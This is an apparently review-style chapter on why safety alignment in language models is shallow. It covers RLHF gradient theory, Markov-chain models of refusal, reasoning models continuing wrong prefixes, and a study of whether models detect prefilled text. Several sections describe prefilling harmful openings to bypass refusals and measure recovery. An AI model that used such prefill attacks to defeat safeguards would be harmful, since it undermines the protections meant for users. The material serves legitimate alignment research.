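The base model's confidence matters most when training supplies the text, but in RLHF the model writes the text, and the whole response receives one reward. Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that such a reward trains only the tokens that affect it. If the first few tokens determine whether a response is harmful, every choice after them gets the same reward, so the reward provides no signal for changing the later predictions.

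### Expected harm as a response unfolds

The argument starts from a function Harm(y) that scores every complete response from 0 to 1. Training minimizes

λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL(p ‖ p₀)

where the average runs over responses that the model p samples, and p₀ is the base model. This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and λ in place of 1/β, so a larger λ puts more weight on avoiding harm.

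Now stop a response after t tokens. The expected harm given the prefix, written hₜ, is the average harm over all the ways in which the model might complete it. Before the first token, h₀ is the model's overall expected harm. After the last token, hₙ is the actual score. In between, hₜ rises and falls from token to token, but its average over the possible next tokens always equals its current value:

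E[hₜ | y₁, … yₜ₋₁] = hₜ₋₁

Suppose a prefix has an expected harm of 0.3 and the next token is equally likely to be one of two words. If one word raises the expected harm to 0.5, the other must lower it to 0.1, because the two must average 0.3. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, as with a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

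Harm information is the variance in harm that a token resolves:

Iₜ = E[ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)² ]

The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, because each step averages to zero whatever came before it. Their variances therefore add up, so I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ equals the total variance of Harm. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the total harm information across all tokens cannot exceed 0.25, however long the response is.

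### The gradient at each token

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to every response gives

∇E[Harm] = E[ Harm(y) · ∇ log p(y) ]

By the chain rule of probability, ∇ log p(y) is a sum with one term per token, sₜ = ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Statisticians call sₜ the score function. It gives the direction of parameter change that would most increase the log-probability of yₜ.

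The first t tokens fix sₜ, so averaging over the possible completions replaces Harm with hₜ. Also, sₜ averages to zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities always add up to one and cannot all rise together. When one of two quantities averages to zero, the average of their product is their covariance. Position t therefore contributes

Gₜ = E[ Cov(hₜ, sₜ | y₁, … yₜ₋₁) ]

In words, making a token more likely changes expected harm only if that token leads to more or less harm than its alternatives.

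Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine the harm score. Equivalently, it is the smallest k after which harm information is zero at every position. Beyond the horizon, hₜ has the same value whichever token comes next, so its covariance with any other quantity is zero and Gₜ is exactly zero.

For cases where a prefix only nearly determines the harm, there is a bound:

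‖Gₜ‖ ≤ √(F · Iₜ)

Here F is an upper limit on the average squared size of the score function. The bound holds because a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations.

The bound scales with the square root of the harm information, so it falls more slowly than the information does. Suppose the first token has harm information 0.16 and 400 later tokens have 0.04 in total, or 0.0001 each. The bound is 0.4√F for the first token and 0.01√F for each later one, but the 400 later bounds add up to 4√F. So the bound shows that each late token receives a weak signal, but not that the early tokens receive most of the total signal.

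### Two worked cases

Suppose the first token begins a harmful response with probability 0.2, and nothing later can change the outcome. Expected harm starts at 0.2 and jumps to 1 or 0. The harm information of the first token is

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

and that of every later token is zero. The harm horizon is 1.

Now let the second token escape from a harmful beginning half the time. Expected harm starts at 0.1. A harmful first token raises it to 0.5 and any other lowers it to 0. The second token then takes the 0.5 to either 1 or 0. The harm information is

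first token: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.04

second token: 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05

The second token now determines more of the harm than the first, and its gradient is no longer zero. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of escaping, a small increase in it lowers expected harm by 0.05 times the increase. The possibility of recovery is therefore enough to create a training signal for it.

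The signal is weak when recovery is rare. With an escape probability of 2%, the second token's harm information is about 0.004, a fortieth of the first token's.

The gradient beyond the horizon is zero only on average over everything the model might write. Each training step uses a limited batch of responses, and in the simplest form of RL, a bad score counts equally against every token in a response. These steps change the late predictions, but the changes cancel out over many batches.

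### Shared parameters and a proposed test

Young also derives a limit on how far training should move the model from the base model. For small λ, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² · Iₜ, so it should be largest where there is most harm information. This derivation gives each position its own parameters, but a transformer shares parameters across positions, and an appendix corrects for this. The gradients from all positions combine into one parameter change, which can alter the predictions at any position, including those beyond the horizon. According to the corrected theory, these late changes are side effects unrelated to harm.

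The proof of that last point shows very little. Beyond the horizon, expected harm is constant for a given prefix, so any change is uncorrelated with it. The shared parameters can still make refusals more likely there. Training that raises the probability of "I cannot" at the first position might also raise it at the fiftieth. If a refusal at the fiftieth token would lower the harm score, then that token was not beyond the horizon.

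The appendix proposes a test that measures the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base model at many positions inside harmful answers. At the same positions, it also measures each model's probability of writing a token that begins a recovery. With separate parameters, the divergence at late positions should be near zero. With shared parameters, it may be well above zero, but the aligned model should be no more likely to recover than its base model. In that case, high divergence at late positions would not be evidence of deep alignment, although *SAVeR²* (2026) treats it as such.

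No published study appears to have run the whole test. Bach and colleagues report the divergence part of it for one model family, with a late value of about 0.5. The closest data on recovery come from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. While looking for the parameters that harmful responses depend on, they recorded how models responded to harmful requests when the response already had a harmful opening. They counted refusals and warnings with a keyword search and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with a separate classifier.

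| Model | Refusals or warnings before further training | After | Harmfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 35% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 87% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 87% | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Mistral's further training taught it to follow instructions but included no explicit safety training. After this training, its responses contained more warnings but were also more harmful, so the keyword count alone is a poor measure of recovery. In the other four pairs, the aligned model warned or refused more often and its responses were less harmful, which is evidence against the prediction that alignment adds no ability to recover.

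The prediction could still hold if these openings were too short to reach the harm horizon. Orgad and colleagues did not vary the length of the openings, so they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues found that longer openings reduced refusals to near zero in most of the aligned models they tested, but they did not report matching rates for the models before alignment, which could have been even lower. Settling the question would require giving long openings to both the base and aligned versions of the same model.

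### Whether the standard objective rules out recovery

Young concludes from the zero gradient that standard alignment objectives cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". The paper is purely theoretical, and this conclusion goes further than its theorems prove.

The zero gradient requires an exact horizon, a point after which no response the model could sample recovers. But a softmax gives every token some probability, as the paper notes elsewhere, so a late refusal is always possible. If the harm score gives any credit for one, late tokens always have some harm information, though the signal may be tiny.

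A tiny gradient is also weak evidence of where training would end if it ran long enough. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also sets out the formula from which DPO is derived, under which the optimal model weights each of the base model's responses by exp(−λ · Harm). If the base model could still end a response either safely (harm score 0) or harmfully (harm score 1) after a given prefix, the optimal model multiplies the odds of a safe ending by exp(λ), whether the prefix ends at position 3 or position 300.

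The constructed two-branch example shows how much this can matter. A response counts as harmful unless it ends as a refusal, and setting λ = 4.3 gives the same refusal rate as retraining only the start.

| | Base model | Only the start retrained | Optimum for λ = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusing start | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Other start ends as a refusal | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| Responses that end as refusals | 30.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
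| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

The optimum recovers from 60% of bad starts and stays closer to the base model than the shallow solution does, so the standard objective does not favour shallow alignment in this example. This is consistent with the result about KL divergence, which holds only for small λ. With λ = 0.1, training would barely align the model, raising the refusal rate from 30.8% to 33.0%.

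The theory does explain well why training might stop far short of the optimum. At the beginning, the gradient on the log-odds of a refusing start is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.96, or about 0.20. The gradient on the log-odds of recovering is 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.014. Once 99% of responses start with a refusal, the recovery gradient has shrunk to 0.0002, which quantifies a point Qi and colleagues made informally about RLHF. The pull of the KL penalty on recovery shrinks by the same factor, so the optimum stays where it was, but the model approaches it extremely slowly. On this reading, shallow alignment results from slow learning, and longer training or better sampling could in principle overcome it.

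The result also depends heavily on how we score a response that does harm before it stops. Suppose a complete harmful answer scores 1 and an answer that breaks off halfway scores 0.5. The optimum then multiplies the odds of stopping by exp(0.5λ), and with λ = 4.3 a 2% chance becomes 15%. If the first half already scores 1, stopping gains nothing and the chance stays at 2%. This case has a true harm horizon, and it is plausible because a refusal at the end doesn't take back dangerous instructions that the response has already given.

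The theory assumes that harm is known, whereas RLHF relies on a reward model's estimate of it. Young notes that a reward model may have its own horizon as an artifact of its training, and may be unreliable on unusual responses. A late refusal after partial compliance is one such response. The experiments with shortened preference data suggest that learned safety judgments form early, though not necessarily within the first few tokens.

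Researchers could estimate harm information, hₜ, by sampling many continuations from each prefix and scoring them for harm, much as Bigelow and colleagues estimated the distribution of final answers at each token. Young reports no such measurements, so the horizon's typical location is still an assumption, as is the idea that most harmful requests have anything like a horizon. The profile of hₜ will also differ between requests, and the theory includes no way to combine the profiles into one measure of depth.

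### Refusal as a state the model does not leave

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) present an earlier theory of how deep alignment should go, but they don't explain why training leaves it shallow. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This description is exact if each state is the entire text in the model's context window, though the number of possible states is then astronomical. A state is absorbing if the process never leaves it.

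They call a model safely aligned if its probability of ever reaching a harmful state is small. Suppose that at each step an undecided response becomes a refusal with probability 0.05, becomes harmful with probability 0.15, and otherwise stays undecided. If both outcomes are final, the response ends up harmful with probability 0.15 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 75%.

Their main theorem models fine-tuning on refusals as a series of additions to the transition probabilities. Each addition raises the probability of staying in a refusal state and is γ times the size of the one before. According to the theorem, after enough steps with a large enough learning rate, the probability of staying comes within any chosen δ of 1. In their example, a refusal initially continues with probability 0.7, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.081. For δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 65 steps.

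The example doesn't quite work, because the sum it uses for the probability of staying eventually exceeds 1. The sum is 0.773 after one step and 0.839 after two, but it passes 1 at the sixth step and is above 1.4 by the sixty-fifth. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the values can exceed 1, and they rescale them in their numerical experiments. The near-certainty in the theorem therefore depends on a rescaling that its formula leaves out.

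For recovery, the more serious limitation is that these additions change only what happens after a refusal. The probability of moving from the other state to a refusal is 0.2 before training and 0.2 after it. In the example with undecided responses, making refusals permanent likewise leaves the risk at 75%. Base models already tend to keep refusing once they have started, so the theorem strengthens the kind of persistence that least needs it. (Young describes this work as a proof of convergence to harmful absorbing states, but the absorbing states in the theorem are refusals.)

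A variant rotates the order of phrases in the training responses so that the refusal appears at every position in turn. In theory this takes fewer steps. In the worked example, however, it also lowers the probability of moving to a refusal from 0.1 in one non-refusing state and 0.2 in the other to zero in both. Kao and colleagues mention that non-refusing states become absorbing, which they see as a risk to the model's usefulness. It would also mean that a response that begins badly never recovers.

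Their experiments with real models gave better results than this example suggests. They trained three models, each with about two billion parameters or fewer, on 100 harmful requests and tested them on HEx-PHI. Gemma's average safety score was 0.35 without this training, 0.42 when the refusal always came first, 0.46 when it came at a random depth and 0.61 with rotation. The judge was a model with only one billion parameters, so small differences between these scores may not mean much.

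They also show that several models can share a safety target. To keep the combined risk of five models below 0.1, keeping each model's risk below 0.02 is enough. Combining models this way can make up for shallow alignment in each, provided they don't all fail on the same requests when the system decides by majority vote.

### Where the two explanations disagree

The two explanations, confident continuations and early reward, apply to different kinds of training. Lyu and colleagues analyze SFT and DPO, where the responses come from a fixed dataset, while the covariance formula describes RL on responses that the model samples. Young extends the conclusion to DPO because it has the same optimum as the RL objective, but its gradients are different. DPO pushes down the probability of every token in a rejected response, including those that come long after the harm is clear, and the covariance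 formula does not imply that the gradients for those tokens vanish.

Within RL, confidence is a special case of low harm information. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 1 − ε, with ε below one half, then the variance that this token can resolve at that prefix is at most ε(1 − ε), or 0.0099 when ε = 0.01. A nearly certain prediction therefore provides little training signal. Low harm information doesn't imply confidence, however, because a model can be unsure how to word a refusal even when every wording is equally safe.

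| Situation at a late token | Update in SFT, from the model's confidence | Average update in RL, from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wording predictable, harm already decided | Small | Zero |
| Wording uncertain, harm already decided | Large | Zero |
| Wording predictable, with a slight chance of recovery | Small | Small |
| Wording uncertain, harm still undecided | Large | Large |

The explanations differ in the second row, which appears to be the common case, since Lyu and colleagues measured late-token probabilities of about 0.5. In that case, small updates are hard to explain by confidence but easy to explain by an early reward. However, an early reward cannot explain shallow alignment after SFT alone, because SFT uses no reward.

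The OLMo models offer a rough comparison because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. When responses began with a harmful opening, Orgad and colleagues found refusals or warnings in 50% of them before SFT, 46% after SFT, 79% after DPO and 87% after RL. Harmfulness at the same four points was 0.67, 0.59, 0.28 and 0.45. The RL stage included no further training on refusals. Neither explanation predicts the large improvement after DPO. That improvement fits more easily with the view that SFT data lacks harmful beginnings, because preference data can include harmful responses for DPO to train against. But the stages also used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

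Training on harmful beginnings doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict that it restores the gradient on later tokens. The gradient could return because the model doesn't expect those tokens, or because of the recovery penalty that Young derives. A better experiment would use the same base model and requests throughout and vary only when the reward becomes clear. One version could reward the model for how its response opens and the other for how it closes. If the model's confidence determines the updates, both versions should change mainly the opening tokens. If the reward does, the second version should change the tokens near the end.

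## Reasoning models given a wrong beginning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before it gives its final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards correct responses. These models get more reward when they correct their own mistakes, and many learn to check their steps, write "wait" and try another approach. If practice at correcting mistakes is enough to overcome the tendency to continue what the first tokens begin, these models should recover well from a wrong beginning.

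### Continuing a failed solution

Two studies from 2025 tested this with nearly the same design. The researchers had a model solve problems many times, kept the first 15% of some failed solutions, and had the same model continue them. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used AIME 2024, 30 problems from a US mathematics competition. For each model, it took one failed opening from each of ten problems that the model sometimes solved. Accuracy over 16 continuations of each opening was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch. The gap was 19.88 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

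Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, also tested openings from correct solutions. For each problem in AIME 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions, they took four correct and four incorrect solutions and sampled eight continuations of each opening. Incorrect openings lowered the accuracy of distilled models by up to 27.5 points, and correct ones raised it by up to 20.2. The effect was already clear with the first 15% of a solution and levelled off at about 35%.

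We should expect effects in both directions, because a model's success rate is an average over its openings, just as expected harm is in Young's analysis. The gap shows how much the opening determines the outcome, but it understates the difference between good and bad openings, because some failed solutions began well and went wrong later. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and its openings come in two equally common kinds that lead to success in 82% and 18% of cases. Of the failed solutions, 18% had the better kind of opening and 82% had the worse. New continuations of those openings therefore succeed in 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.18, or about 30%, of cases. That is 20 points below the model's overall success rate, although the two kinds of opening differ by 64 points.

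### Bad openings and hard problems

A wrong opening may be followed by a wrong answer because it misleads the model, or because the problem is so hard that both are likely to be wrong. Difficulty alone can produce a large gap in success rates between attempts that begin well and those that don't. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and begins well at the same rates, but the opening has no effect on the outcome. If it attempts each problem equally often, the attempts that begin well succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases, and the others in 32%.

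The two studies of failed openings largely avoid this confound by comparing accuracy on the same problems with and without a given opening. One experiment in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is more exposed to it. The researchers treated everything a model wrote before its first "Alternatively" as the first step, and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model was correct 40 percentage points less often than when it was right. They left out problems that the model always or never solved and sorted the rest into three bands of difficulty. The gap was 43 points in the hardest band and 33 in the easiest, but problems within a band still differ in difficulty. An early answer can also be wrong because the first step is unfinished.

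Their second experiment is better controlled. They took the summary that followed a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and used the rest as a first step. In one version, they changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The distilled model reached the correct answer 94.8% of the time with the right number and 28.5% with the wrong one. Qwen3-8B went from 71.4% to 37.0%. The problem and nearly all the text were the same in both versions, so the false number must have caused the drop. However, a finished argument with one altered result is an unusual way to begin, and is probably more persuasive than an ordinary wrong first step.

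*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that problem difficulty can greatly distort claims about early signs of failure. It tested a probe of a distilled model's activations at the fourth token of a solution and found that the probe mostly detected which problems were hard. Given a successful and a failed attempt drawn from a pool of 128 problems, the probe scored the successful one higher 84.9% of the time. When both attempts were at the same problem, this fell to 49.6%, which is no better than chance. On a public collection of 192,315 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on the results of other attempts at the same problem reached 87.3%.

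This doesn't undermine the experiments with failed openings, which changed the opening and measured what followed. Four tokens are also far less than 15% of a solution. But researchers need to compare attempts at the same problem before treating a correlation between early signs and final answers as evidence of persistence.

Token limits may also confound the results, since a late cut leaves less work to do and a continuation may succeed simply because the rest now fits within the limit. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that were allowed as many tokens in total, using 89 problems and two small models. A partial solution gave a clear advantage that a fresh start could not match in only one of the 178 problem-model combinations. Continuing did better than starting again in the nine cases where the totals matched exactly, but fresh attempts usually caught up when allowed more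 tokens. Good partial solutions thus mostly saved tokens and seldom led to answers that fresh attempts could not reach.

### Ways out of a wrong beginning

Inserting words of doubt helps reasoning models only a little. When Sun and colleagues added "wait" and "however" after failed openings, accuracy recovered by at most 9.2 points. By contrast, Tsui found that "Wait" removed most of the blind spot in models that don't reason at length. In Tsui's tests the word often followed a single simple error, while in Sun's it followed a long stretch of plausible work and didn't show what was wrong with it. Reasoning models also often write "wait" and then go on as before, so the word is weaker evidence that a correction is coming.

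Noticing the error may be the harder part. In tests on four open models, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that inserted statements of uncertainty, written as percentages, steered models away from wrong paths. The models rarely detected errors on their own, and they solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the location of the error was known. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow a visible failure, such as a contradiction, from those prompted by doubt alone. Reasoning models consistently made corrections of the second kind, which ordinary models almost never did. Even so, most corrections followed a visible failure, and a wrong assumption that leads to no contradiction gives the model no such failure to react to.

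Seeing other attempts at the same problem can help a model recover from a wrong beginning. In the method from *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, several attempts run in parallel, and every few thousand tokens each one writes a summary of at most 256 tokens and receives summaries from some of the others. With failed openings, this cut the 14-billion-parameter model's gap from 19.88 to 7.81 points. The false start stays in the text, but the model now also sees different lines of reasoning. Even when every attempt began with a failed opening 30% of a solution long, exchanging summaries raised accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. The summaries had less effect later in a solution. In QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, they changed the course of 18% of attempts after 8,000 tokens and 6% after 24,000.

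Smaller models sometimes handled the summaries badly, so the same researchers fine-tuned them on successful solutions that included such exchanges. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% on three mathematics benchmarks when working alone, 48.0% with the exchange and 49.9% after the extra training. Fine-tuning on solutions without exchanges lowered the average slightly, to 40.4%.

A more direct remedy is to delete the wrong part. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment that later checking fails to undo. A language model that knew the correct answers searched 484 failed solutions for such traps and found them in 89%. This high figure is partly to be expected, because solutions in which a model undid its wrong commitment would often not have failed. The first fifth of the solution contained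 44% of the traps.

The more useful experiment cut failed solutions at different points and sampled new continuations from each cut. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model size | Cut at the wrong commitment | Cut at a later attempt to check | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
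| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment led to more correct solutions than keeping it and resuming where the model had begun to doubt its work. Both conditions used the same kind of failed solution, so the wrong text does seem to mislead the model. But more than 80% of continuations failed even without it. Many probably failed because the problems were hard, though the comparison didn't include attempts from scratch, so it can't show whether the remaining text helped or hurt.

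Chen and colleagues then trained a small model to predict where a trap lies and how likely the solver is to escape it, and used these predictions to restart solutions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.0% to 68.5% for the 20-billion-parameter model.

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) also learn where to cut a model's reasoning. They cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten points each and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples they show, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low. Inserting "wait", an instruction to try another way, or even "turtle" into the model's reasoning changed little, while the same text worked much better as a new user message. In their full method, a small network chooses where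 to cut, and the method then adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." Across four models and six benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%.

Part of that gain may come from the model finishing within the token limit more often. The method keeps the original limit, counts attempts without an answer as failures, and prompts the model to be brief. Before correction, Qwen3-4B scored only 32.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.75% in the study by Sun and colleagues, who allowed 10,240 tokens. The lower score suggests that many attempts ran out of tokens.

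Discarding weak openings before the model finishes them can also help. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a reward model, and completed only the best 16. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens.

### How reinforcement learning changes the start

If openings matter so much, training could concentrate on them. Sun and colleagues start by training on only the first 15% of each response, then extend this to 35% in steps whenever accuracy stops improving. They score an opening by sampling eight continuations and counting how many of the nine responses, including the original, are correct. Qwen3-8B's average on five benchmarks rose from 59.7% to 74.3%, with training on only about a quarter of the tokens. DAPO, a standard method that trains on every token, reached 68.9%.

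The repeated scoring seems to matter as much as the focus on openings. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% with eight continuations per opening but 60.5% with one, which is below DAPO's 64.4%. The method makes bad beginnings rarer but doesn't directly teach recovery, because it excludes the later tokens, where recovery would happen.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also strongly affects the start of a response, and this has a side effect. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, so they could measure which solutions a model stops finding. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

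| | After 50 training steps | After 275 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that are correct | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts | 33.7% | 11.1% |
| Completes a chosen type of solution, start supplied | 11.3% | 21.2% |
| Completes a chosen type of solution, start not supplied | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The model became more accurate while finding a third as many of the solutions, but it could still complete the others when given their beginnings. It had used 28 types of solution at step 50 that it never produced in 320 attempts at step 275. When the step-275 model was given the first number and operation of one of these types, it reached a correct solution of that type 52.9% of the time, slightly more than at step 50. Zhou and Li also scored a set of correct solutions with the models from steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average log-probability per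 token fell by 4.50 up to the first operation, which divides the probability by about 90, and by 0.28 after it, which divides the probability by 1.3.

This resembles shallow alignment, since training mainly changed which beginnings the model chooses. It also fits Huang and colleagues' result on rarely written prefixes, since a model has few chances to be rewarded for a type of solution it now rarely writes. But in Countdown, only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the start, which leaves little room for later changes. On longer problems, Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that a 7-billion-parameter base model had used and its RL-trained version had dropped. Given these, the trained version reached the correct answer in 85.0% of cases on school mathematics and 71.3% on competition problems.

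Training does not always narrow the ways a model begins. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation, which is higher when a model begins in more varied ways. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters lowered this entropy from 1.06 to 0.74. In OLMo-3, a model of the same size, the entropy was 1.19 after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RL, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3%. The two models come from different families and were trained on different data, so the order of training may not explain the difference.

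Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that the training data can cause narrowing too. They fine-tuned small models on a version of the path-star task in which the example solutions choose the right branch without showing why. Single attempts improved, but with longer training, the chance of at least one success in many attempts fell. The models had come to give almost all the probability to one first branch, whether it was right or wrong. This decline did not occur when the example solutions worked backwards from the goal or included a short reason for the choice. Reinforcement learning produced the same contrast between forward and backward solutions.

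In another test, half the training solutions to school math problems were written in ordinary language and half in program code. The decline was severe when each problem appeared in only one form and slight when each appeared in both. The models had apparently learned to choose a form based on irrelevant features of the question.

### The first word of a distilled model

Distilled models make a similar choice with their first word. DeepSeek trained them on solutions from two of its models, one that usually goes straight to the answer and one that checks and backtracks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the first word largely determines which style follows. "Okay" and "Alright" lead to long solutions with more checking, while "To" leads to short ones. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, the models tended to use the short style, but forcing the long one improved results by up to 60%. On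 questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length, but the short style did better.

A reasoning model's first word can affect the length of its solution directly, not only through the text it leads to. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Opening* by replacing the first token of an existing solution, keeping the next 199 tokens unchanged, and having the model continue. On school mathematics problems, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote another 1,461 tokens on average when the solution began with "Okay" or "Alright". When "To" replaced those words, it wrote 419, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. Replacing a word typical of short solutions with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 to 510 tokens, but in the 7-billion-parameter model the same change raised it only from 43 to 75.

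The first token can influence a solution directly, even after 199 tokens of other evidence about its style. This influence is concentrated in about 10% of positions, which accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference between the predictions that followed the two kinds of opening. Blocking the network's access to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in length by 51% to 96%.

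A model can also start from a guess it never writes down. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated such guesses by making reasoning models answer at once, 64 times per question. On three of their test sets, solutions were 21% to 43% longer when the guesses were further from the model's eventual answer. When the researchers deleted the question as soon as the model reached an answer, the reasoning that followed shrank by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. Here, an early guess prolongs checking instead of preventing it, and the checking is often wasted on an answer that was already right.

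### Stronger models

The effect may be weaker in larger models, but the evidence is thin. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Seven of the eight open reasoning models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower, or about two to six problems, than when they solved the same problems from scratch. The largest, Qwen3-235B, solved 47.2% either way. The trap-based restarts of Chen and colleagues also did not help a 120-billion-parameter model, whose average went from 80.6% to 79.2%.

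Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better recovery. Other developers made two models by further training a distilled 32-billion-parameter model. On the same 53 problems, both solved far more than the original when starting from scratch, but they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points after a flawed first step, while the original lost 3.7. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), which trains models on flawed openings, likewise found that a model with similar overall accuracy to others could lose much more accuracy as the wrong prefix grew.

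The autumn 2026 studies did not run these tests on the leading commercial models. Liu and colleagues used distilled models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the four models in the main comparison by Jeon and colleagues had between 4 and 32 billion. Limited access to commercial models is part of the reason. In 2025, Liao and colleagues could not insert the flawed step into the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they put it in the user's message. The results differed from those for open models, as one would expect if a model treats a user's mistake differently from its own.

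## Whether a model treats inserted words as its own

A model may infer that someone else wrote the start of its response if the style is unfamiliar or if it would have given the opposite answer. It may then respond differently, although experimenters who prefill a wrong or harmful start usually assume that the model will continue it like its own writing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own output prefill awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published their study.

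### A test with harmless preferences

Harmful prefills are a poor test of this ability, because a model may refuse to continue them without noticing that anyone inserted them. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 questions about trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept those where it chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, this left 652 questions.

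In the main test, the model itself wrote a text arguing for one of the options, on instruction. The researchers then inserted this text in one of three places:

- at the start of the model's reasoning, breaking off in mid-sentence
- at the start of its answer, breaking off after about 25 words
- as a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for one final choice.

To measure detection, the researchers asked the model after its response whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the response ultimately rejected the position in the inserted text. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed the model's usual preference. When nothing had been inserted, Opus 4.5 never claimed that any of the text wasn't its own.

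| Place of the inserted text | Flagged as inserted | Flagged, but followed anyway | Not flagged, but not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 often followed inserted text even when it recognized it. When the text was at the start of the answer, the model followed it in 80% of the cases that it later flagged as not its own. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference in about two thirds of the flagged cases and 38% of the others. But recognition may not have caused these reversals, because the model was asked about authorship only afterwards. It may have noticed that its response changed sides and taken the contradiction as a sign of tampering. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged an earlier answer, half of its explanations mentioned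 such a contradiction.

The detection rates also depend on how the researchers ask. With the most effective method they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the texts inserted into its reasoning. Warning the model about prefills raised its resistance to them by 17 to 45 percentage points, but also raised the share of its own earlier answers that it abandoned from 1% to 12%.

### Style and preference

Detection and resistance depend on different cues. To separate these cues, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted texts in their own styles while keeping the same position and arguments. Opus 4.5's odds of detecting an insertion were 4.7 times as high when the text was in another model's style, and 1.7 times as high when the text opposed its preference. Its odds of resisting were 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference, while another model's style had almost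 no effect once the analysis accounted for differences between questions.

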